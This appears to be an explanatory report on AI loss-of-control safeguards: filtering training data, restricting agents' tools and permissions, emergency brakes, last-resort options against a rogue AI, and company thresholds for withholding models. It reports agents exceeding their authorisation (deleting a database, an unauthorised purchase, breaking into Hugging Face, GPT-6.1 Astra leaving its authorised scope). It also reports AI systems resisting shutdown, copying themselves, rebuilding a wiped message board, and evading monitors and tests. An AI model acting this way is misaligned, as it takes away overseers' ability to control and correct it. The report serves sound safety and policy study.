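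Attackers' access to the data may therefore matter more than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect a dataset of truly dangerous material to require rarer expertise. This is a reasonable argument for filtering out weapons knowledge that few people have, but a poor one for filtering out data on viral proteins, whose sequences anyone can download.

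The strongest resistance to retraining reported in 2026 came from combining the two methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps, so that the model kept losing whatever medical knowledge it had picked up from the remaining data. A model trained this way, with just over 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model that was only filtered before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed three times as much. Performance on general text hardly suffered.

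The combined method withstood about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone, but both amounts were very small. Filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens of medical text and the combined method after about 2.1 million, which is roughly 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. That ability may return sooner than the ability to answer exam questions, so their totals do not contradict the hundreds of millions of tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker who can fine-tune a model could still train it on either amount. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds the theoretical objection that keeping documents out of training does not determine how quickly a model could learn their contents later.

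All of these attacks require the model's parameters. They therefore matter greatly for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, but much less for a model that stays on its developer's servers, unless someone steals it. For a closed model, the main weakness of filtering is that any user can paste text containing the missing knowledge into a prompt, as in the abstracts test.

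### What developers filter, and what is lost

Outsiders can rarely tell how much filtering companies do. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model (*Fortune*, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told *Fortune* that the big companies could easily do such work but "are incredibly secretive" about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes less advanced filtering, which removes personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future work.

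The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, rates careful selection of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. Its contributors want developers to share filters for material such as weapons protocols, since no company gains from training on it. But they acknowledge that nobody yet understands which kinds of ability data selection works for. They are less confident about unlearning, which they say makes models safer but prevents some good uses of the forgotten ability. Researchers have also struggled to make unlearning robust. Casper was one of the document's three lead writers, so its praise for filtering is not entirely independent of *Deep Ignorance*.

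Removing dangerous knowledge also removes good uses of it. One of the six topics in the WMDP-Bio test is viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapists use to carry healthy genes into a patient's cells. A model that knows nothing about them is safer in the hands of a terrorist, but it also can't help a gene therapist with them. Removal also damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, adding RMU to a filtered model made the damage to answers on biology about two and a half times as large, although they wanted to preserve biology.

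A developer could recover some of these uses by producing two versions of a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in a separate group of parameters, which they could then delete. When some of the training documents were mislabeled, this gave a better balance than filtering between removing the chosen knowledge and keeping the rest. The developer could keep the complete version for vetted researchers and release the other. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of filtering the knowledge out and letting trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use information it is given, which was a weakness in the abstracts test.

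### Facts that a filter can remove and skills that it cannot

Removing knowledge of pathogens from a model would limit the harm a rogue AI could do after escaping control, but it would hardly affect the chance of an escape. The reduction in harm would also be smaller than it is for human misuse. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who has to find dangerous text for a filtered model gains little from the model, because he could have read the text himself. That argument doesn't apply to an agent with a web browser, which can find the text itself and, judging by the abstracts test, make good use of it.

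The abilities that would help an agent escape are harder to remove because they are mostly general skills. Facts about a particular pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, and a model that never reads those documents has few other ways to learn them. But a model can learn planning, deception, persuasion and how to infer what other people believe from ordinary text. The accounts agent described earlier could learn to write a convincing letter to the bank from the same millions of letters, novels and arguments that teach it to write to suppliers. Unlearning has the same problem, because the developer would have to sort text into a set to forget and a set to keep, and almost any story in which one character misleads another could go into either.

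Hacking falls between these cases. A filter could remove published instructions for breaking into particular systems, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive security work, among the abilities for which filtering has not been shown to work. An agent that can find a flaw in order to repair it can already do much of the work needed to exploit it. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which no training document could have described.

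Models can also learn abilities from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English web pages that contained occasional French phrases. So a filter would have to be extremely thorough to remove a skill that nearly every document uses. Filtering pretraining data also has no effect on what a model learns afterwards, such as the habit of cooperating that OpenAI's agents acquired in later training.

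The most plausible candidates for filtering are facts about AI oversight. Bengio and colleagues link seven abilities to loss of control, and two of them, situational awareness and oversight evasion, depend partly on such facts. A model is more likely to recognise a safety test if it has read how researchers build them, and more likely to get past a monitor if it knows what monitors look for. These descriptions are mostly in research papers and technical posts, which a classifier could identify about as easily as papers on virology, and few customers would miss them. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme, deceive, sabotage or cheat on its training rewards, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on measuring how much discussion of control and evaluation methods common training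 datasets contain, in the hope of training models without it and seeing how they behave.

Such a filter would probably help only a little, because an agent can infer a good deal from its situation and read about oversight while it works. Leaving the ExploitGym paper out of the training data, for instance, would not have kept it from OpenAI's agents once they could reach the internet. The filter would also hinder safety research, since a model ignorant of monitoring is a poor assistant to the people who design monitors. A developer can more easily leave out details of its own network and alarms, because doing so would not make the model less useful to customers, though an agent working on that network would still come across some of them.

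Chen and colleagues hope that filtering would also make models less inclined to misbehave, but the evidence is mixed. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic, citing emerging evidence that the choice of pretraining data can shape harmful propensities as well as capabilities. Scheming may depend more on specific ideas than rudeness does, in which case removing those ideas could help. To test this, researchers would need to compare filtered and unfiltered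 models that are capable enough to scheme. The small models in *Deep Ignorance* and the medical experiments are far less capable than that.

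## Restricting an AI's tools and permissions, and planning for loss of control

A developer that can't remove planning or persuasion from a model can still restrict what the model can do with them. For example, an agent that plans well but can't send messages or run programs can only write its plan down for someone to read. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argue for such restrictions. The report is meant for officials and companies that want to act before researchers agree on which abilities are dangerous. Other researchers have studied what people could do once a system is out of control, and found mostly poor options.

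### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could apply, so they reviewed 130 works on the subject and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

They divide events into three categories. A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. In one of their examples, a coding agent deleted a database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category, including one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and people slowly regain control after taking the systems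 offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios fall into this category, and all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They adjusted for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which the US government, in 2011, treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They don't count anything below the boundary as loss of control, so the break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly be only a deviation.

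Cost is a poor guide to how close an incident came to disaster, because the damage may be low only because someone stopped the system early. Stix and colleagues also meant to measure persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) separately from severity, but they used the same cost estimate for both. Their scale therefore can't represent agents that do little damage but are hard to get rid of, like those that rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but leave the question of how to recognise them to later research.

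### Why the Playbook sets abilities aside

A rule that limits AI systems by their abilities has to specify which abilities matter and how much of each is too much. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on either. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models both list deception and self-replication, but only the report lists persuasion and hacking, and the code includes tendencies such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about what each ability consists of. Some think a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication and adaptation becomes a danger, and others do not.

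Even if researchers agreed on a list of abilities, they could not yet say at what level each becomes dangerous. Companies have set thresholds for some of them, but they measure the abilities in different ways and do not define the thresholds in terms of loss of control. Separate thresholds can also miss combinations. A model that is moderately good at deception and hacking might stay below the threshold for each and still be dangerous because it can do both. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), at the American policy research organisation RAND, had reported the same lack of consensus four months earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

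Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things outside the model that a company or regulator can check today: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what the system does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets both work for the armed forces, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. A failure there would do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples of such contexts are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

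For any other use, the company asks whether the system needs each affordance to do its job. If it does, the company considers everything the affordance would make possible, including unintended uses, and then grants only the permissions the task requires. It repeats the review at fixed intervals and whenever the risks change.

This method doesn't need an agreed threshold, but somebody still has to judge how resourceful a system is to work out what it could do with a tool. A company that underestimates its agent will approve tools it should have withheld. The package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board, for example, would have looked harmless.

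### An agent in a power company

Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity network wants an agent in its control room. The agent is to forecast demand, watch the sensor readings for faults, and work out how to reroute power when a line fails. The network is critical infrastructure, so any mistake could be serious, but an agent that only gives advice is in a less dangerous position than one that operates the network. The company decides to begin with advice. Applying the Playbook's steps, it might arrive at these restrictions:

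| Tool | What the agent may do | What the company withholds | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Read a copy that arrives over a one-way link | Any connection back to the sensors | The agent can't request a fresh reading when one looks wrong |
| Switches | Draft a switching plan for an engineer | Opening or closing a switch | Every repair waits for an engineer |
| Internet | Read weather forecasts that the company downloads | Browsing and outside services | The agent can't look up a manual or follow news of a wildfire |
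| Messages | Write to a screen in the control room | Email, telephone and contact with other agents | Staff must call out the repair crews themselves |
| Code | Run the company's approved network simulations | Writing and running its own programs | The agent can't build a new analysis for an unusual fault |
| Accounts | Use one login that expires after each shift | Creating accounts or changing its own access | Staff must renew the login |

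The restriction on switches has the biggest drawback. If a storm brings down a line at night, the agent may take only seconds to find a safe way to restore power, but several thousand households stay without power for the ten minutes the engineer needs to check the plan. The check lets the engineer catch a bad plan before it damages equipment or cuts power to a hospital.

That trade-off gets worse in a severe storm. With 40 faults at once, the last households in the queue could wait for hours, so the engineer will be tempted to approve plans without reading them. The restriction would then still cause delays but give little protection. The company could instead let the agent operate on its own a few switches that each serve a small area. The control system should enforce that limit by rejecting the agent's commands to any other switch, rather than relying on an instruction to the agent.

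The agent could also cause trouble without operating a switch. If the company's trading software automatically buys electricity based on the agent's forecasts, a bad forecast could leave the region short of power. Neighbouring networks that use the same model might get the same bad forecast on the same evening. Stix and colleagues want companies to look for such chains of failure before deployment, partly through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

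They also warn that a more advanced system might manipulate badly informed users into giving it more access. The agent in the control room would hardly need to lie to do this. After every storm, it could point out that power would have returned sooner if it had been allowed to close the switches itself, and a tired engineer might agree. The company can reduce this risk by leaving access decisions to someone who doesn't work with the agent and has time to consider the request.

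### How long the restrictions would last

Stix and colleagues expect restrictions to weaken over time, because each one makes the system less useful. If one power company lets its agent operate the switches and restores power faster, a neighbouring company's customers will ask why their company doesn't do the same. Armed forces face similar pressure from their rivals. Stix and colleagues argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause loss of control if something triggers it.

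The trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction, a fault in a system that has no wrong goal. Solving the alignment problem would remove only misalignment. Nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction, so they conclude that a society in this state should expect to face loss of control sooner or later.

Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so "sooner or later" could mean centuries if the yearly chance of a disaster is small enough. Their example of a pure malfunction is also mild. When users asked some early language models about the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Faults like this make a system less competent, but a system would have to be very competent to resist everyone trying to stop it. The argument is more convincing for bounded loss of control, because an agent with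 authority over a region's power switches could cause a long blackout through a simple fault, without any skill at evading people.

Stix and colleagues would prefer that society avoid this state. If society does enter it, they recommend strict testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can affect, along with emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

### Preparing for an emergency

Governments already plan for emergencies without knowing when they will happen or what form they will take. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning for methods the US government could use against AI threats, and one of its three scenarios was loss of control. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found gaps at every stage of a possible response.

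Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. If someone notices a problem, no clear threshold determines when it becomes an emergency. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough to contain the system, especially if it gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

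Somani and colleagues want developers to plan how staff should escalate concerns, and to practise doing so. The following summer, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let a run continue despite an alert. A plan that names the person who can stop a run and specifies what evidence is enough makes that mistake less likely. It should also protect that person from blame for false alarms, since most alarms will be false and stopping an expensive run for nothing is embarrassing.

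The operator can stop the system itself by ending the model's processes. If that fails, or if the operator doesn't know which processes are involved, it can disconnect part of the network or cut the power to a data centre. Each step affects more people than the last, because a data centre usually serves many customers who have nothing to do with the rogue system. This is a reason to decide beforehand who may order each step. An engineer on the night shift should be able to stop one agent, but a government might want to decide whether to switch off a data centre that hospitals use.

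Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research covers what to do after control is lost, and divides the task into response and resilience. Response means containing the system and neutralising the threat. Resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident does less damage. In the power company, this would include keeping enough trained staff to run the network without the agent.

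Governments have started to ask for some of this. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told China's Politburo that the country needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could adapt AI companies' safety policies, because these policies already combine tests before release with measures planned for each level of danger. In the United States, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers on 9 October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to. The two countries have also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

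Reports are useful in an emergency only if the people who receive them have rehearsed what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rehearsal, a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a major cyberattack. According to RAND's full account, they learned only after about a week of game time that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for no known reason.

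That delay turned out to be realistic. OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. An emergency plan that starts only after someone confirms that an AI is responsible would probably start too late. The plan therefore needs to begin with steps that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as isolating the affected servers and preserving their records.

### What RAND found about last resorts

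In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do to the computers running the AI, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulses and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The electricity grid might suffer more than the AI, leaving people without the power and communications they would need to fight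 it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would avoid the nuclear danger, but the internet has no central switch. The US government would have to take control of either most of the largest network operators, many of which are foreign, or the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory. The directory is the easier target because nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of it, so most lookups would still work for about a day. Vermeer judges that it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole network in time, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables.

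Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banking, industrial control systems, public safety and military operations. It would only slow the AI's spread, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this without the internet.

The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but no such programs exist, and any that were built could get out of control themselves. A program restricted enough to be safe might be too limited to defeat an unrestricted one. But its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power from machines it had broken into.

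Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so countries should prevent one from arising and plan a joint response in advance. This conclusion does not cover local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, which he deliberately left out but considers likely to be critical parts of any overall strategy. Where people can identify specific targets, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres, for example, would probably be better than detonating nuclear weapons. The findings are therefore a strong argument for acting while a rogue AI is still in a few known places.

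### Microsoft's calls for an emergency brake

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has argued for years that AI needs an emergency brake. He compared it to the brakes on buses and trains in an interview described in Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* (2024). In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, he made more specific proposals.

Smith wants a brake on AI systems that control critical infrastructure or autonomous machines. According to SMARTmania's *I mléko je regulovanější než AI, stěžuje si prezident Microsoftu*, he thinks that the company operating the model and the cloud provider hosting it should each have one, and that governments should have the power to switch systems off, just as they can ground aircraft. He also wants companies to be legally required to report incidents and to tell victims when an agent breaks into their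 systems. ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules* adds that he wants independent government bodies to evaluate new AI technology.

When regulators ground aircraft, they forbid takeoffs but let planes already in the air land. An AI agent halfway through rerouting a city's electricity is like a plane in flight, because stopping it immediately may leave the network in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. To be able to stop the agent safely, the power company would need to break its work into steps that each leave the network stable, and have engineers ready to take over. As the company comes to depend on the agent, its engineers get less practice and stopping the agent becomes more disruptive.

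Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote on 10 October that companies should assume a model has been compromised and "contain it from the start". He wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. He also recommends keeping tamper-proof records and using more than one model for critical decisions. Using several models would help with the problem of neighbouring power networks all making the same mistake, if the models differ enough to make different mistakes.

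Nadella's advice closely resembles the Playbook's. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that a customer does not have to rely on the developer's assurances. The advice also suits Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, supplies AI models to other companies, and would probably sell many of the controls he recommends. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but a cloud provider that can stop a customer's model would also need outside scrutiny, since stopping a large customer's model would cost it money.

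Lawmakers have had trouble requiring such a brake. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports limited optimism overall among 24 US experts who assessed 11 categories of measures in early 2025. The experts answered more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so some may have changed their minds since.

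### Whether a capable system could avoid the brake

One objection to an emergency brake is that a sufficiently capable system would act before anyone used it. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Gruetzemacher also cites recent research in which AI systems resisted shutdown.

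A company can still shut down a model that runs in several data centres, provided it controls them all and knows where every copy is running. When OpenAI shut down its rogue research models in July, it at first overlooked one version. Copies on someone else's computers are far more dangerous, because the developer has no authority over those machines and may not know about them.

Nadella proposes keeping the controls outside the model in case it resists them. According to Fakti.bg's *Microsoft CEO Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ for AI*, he would separate the model from the software that coordinates its work and from the list of actions it may take, so that the restrictions remain if the model's behaviour changes. An engineer who can cut off the computing power can stop the model without its cooperation. This works well against a model that ignores an order to stop, but is less useful against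 one that has already copied itself elsewhere or that gives the engineer no reason to suspect anything.

The Playbook's restrictions help prevent an agent from copying itself to other computers, because it can't do so if it can't reach its own parameters, open accounts or contact outside computers. These limits reduce the harm that an agent can cause in its job and also keep it where it can be stopped. They have to be in place before an emergency, but the companies with the most to gain from autonomous agents have the strongest reasons to relax them.

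A brake also works better with early warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels, the highest of which means that control mechanisms have broken down and corrections no longer work. According to the report, loss of control would emerge gradually in most cases, giving people time to act at the lower levels. The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's agents had been trying to get online for two months before the break-in, which would have been long enough for a response, but once the attack began, hundreds of them joined within a day.

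If every control on an AI fails, the remaining defence is to make the outside world harder to damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect critical infrastructure so well that even an attack by a superintelligent system would fail. Such protection would also work against human attackers and altered open-weight models, which controls in a developer's data centre cannot stop. It is very uncertain whether anyone could build defences that strong, but weaker ones would still be useful. A power company could install interlocks, which block a damaging command whoever sends it, and have its staff practise running the network by hand. Both measures would also help in an ordinary storm.

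## Company thresholds for holding back a model

Many developers have written policies on when they would refuse to sell a model. Such a policy typically lists the abilities the company considers dangerous, defines a threshold for each, and describes what the company will do if a model reaches one. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, though their written thresholds explain only some of those decisions.

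### How a company safety policy works

METR introduced the idea of thresholds for holding back a model in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. They most often cover help with biological weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover a model that copies itself to other servers or deceives its developers, although these abilities matter more for loss of control.

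Most companies define their thresholds in words. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It meets the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work itself once somebody connects it to the right equipment. xAI and Magic rely more on test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a high score is weak evidence of a model's abilities if the model saw the answers in training.

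To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company might run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at part of a dangerous task when they have the model's help. It might also compare the model's answers with experts' answers. Testers need to get the best performance they can from the model, because a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a dangerous model look harmless. Only seven of the twelve policies include this step. Someone then has to judge whether the results amount to "meaningful" help, because test scores alone can't determine that.

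Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides.

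All twelve policies include safeguards on release, and eleven include measures to protect a model's parameters from theft. Fewer companies commit to stopping, with nine stating conditions for not releasing a model and eight for halting its development. METR counted Anthropic among the eight based on a policy that Anthropic replaced two months later.

### GPT-6 Astra's rating and release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

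OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and told the White House that it planned to delay the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, when a well-protected browser opened a file that Astra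 had prepared, Astra's code broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The rating took some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and the published examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but a developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited the word "many" to argue that the evidence was insufficient.

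Two days later OpenAI released the model, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Reaching the framework's highest level thus delayed Astra's release by weeks and changed its terms, but did not prevent it. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and refuses a wider range of them from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers that watch for misuse are the next layer of protection for requests that Astra doesn't refuse. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, and wider access for people who defend computer systems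 was to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme.

OpenAI has warned that these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks that have nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running in another company's software through OpenAI's programming interface just stops.

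OpenAI tested separately whether Astra would start hacking on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is an improvement on the behaviour that caused the summer's trouble. But, as with its monitors, OpenAI tested Astra on the incident the company had already learned from, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in different situations.

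The public version of Astra is the same model with a stronger tendency to refuse and more supervision. A thief who copied the parameters could therefore train away the refusals and would escape the classifiers. This is one reason the company encrypts its saved copies of the model.

### Selling one version and withholding another

Anthropic had been stricter earlier in the year with Claude Mythos Preview, giving access only to chosen organisations through a programme called Glasswing. Nobody else could send the model prompts, which prevented outsiders from jailbreaking it but also from using it for harmless work.

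Anthropic later found a way to sell a model's harmless uses by offering it under two names, Fable with stronger safeguards and Mythos with fewer. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). This gives the public most of the model's usefulness, but Fable's safeguards have to withstand attempts at misuse by anyone with an account. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also gives only vetted defenders access to its most capable hacking model, so businesses can buy only models a step below the most capable.

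Anthropic's current thresholds did not require it to withhold a model for its hacking ability. The latest public version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The version that METR examined in 2025 still covered hacking to some extent. A company can evidently be more careful than its policy requires, but customers and rivals can't tell from the policy when it will be.

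OpenAI's decision about Astra's successor also depended on more than the model's ability. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back but gives only a general reason, that OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards.

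According to the newspaper, the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its tendency to go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's thresholds cover abilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement), and none covers disobedience. But OpenAI holds that a model with Critical hacking ability needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users, and GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor. A tendency to overstep that would be a nuisance in a weak model is therefore a reason to withhold a strong one. At the start of the same month, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, citing in particular its respect for authorised scope, so good results for one version evidently don't remove the need to test the next.

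Anthropic took a broader step in November and paused the general release of all new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company aimed to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. Like the restriction on Mythos, the pause was voluntary. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop when its safeguards fell behind.

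### What Anthropic changed about pausing

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models and the protections they needed into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not comply with its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

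Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company cites a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

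Some commitments to delay remain, but they apply only to what the policy calls highly capable models, and only in certain situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
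| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
| A competitor with weak protections is level or ahead | None |

The last row is not in the policy but follows from the others. It describes the situation in which people would most want somebody to slow down, but Anthropic argues that a lone company cannot improve that situation by stopping.

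Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable once it passes the threshold for automated AI research. It passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, a combined gain of 9 times. At double speed, the company would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 81 times. A model could be dangerous in several ways long before it reached this threshold, and the policy would not oblige Anthropic to delay it.

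The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely consider the change a broken promise. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth much. Anthropic answers that it gave up the obligation to pause but kept the option. In April, after comments from readers, it added a sentence to the policy saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in November it did pause.

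Whether a pause is an obligation or an option matters most when stopping is expensive. Under the old promise, employees, customers and investors would have known in advance that a certain finding meant a pause. Now the company's leaders have to justify each pause at the time, against whatever revenue it would lose them. But the old promise depended on the company's willingness to keep it, and Anthropic removed it before ever having to stop training under it. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, with one company paused while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

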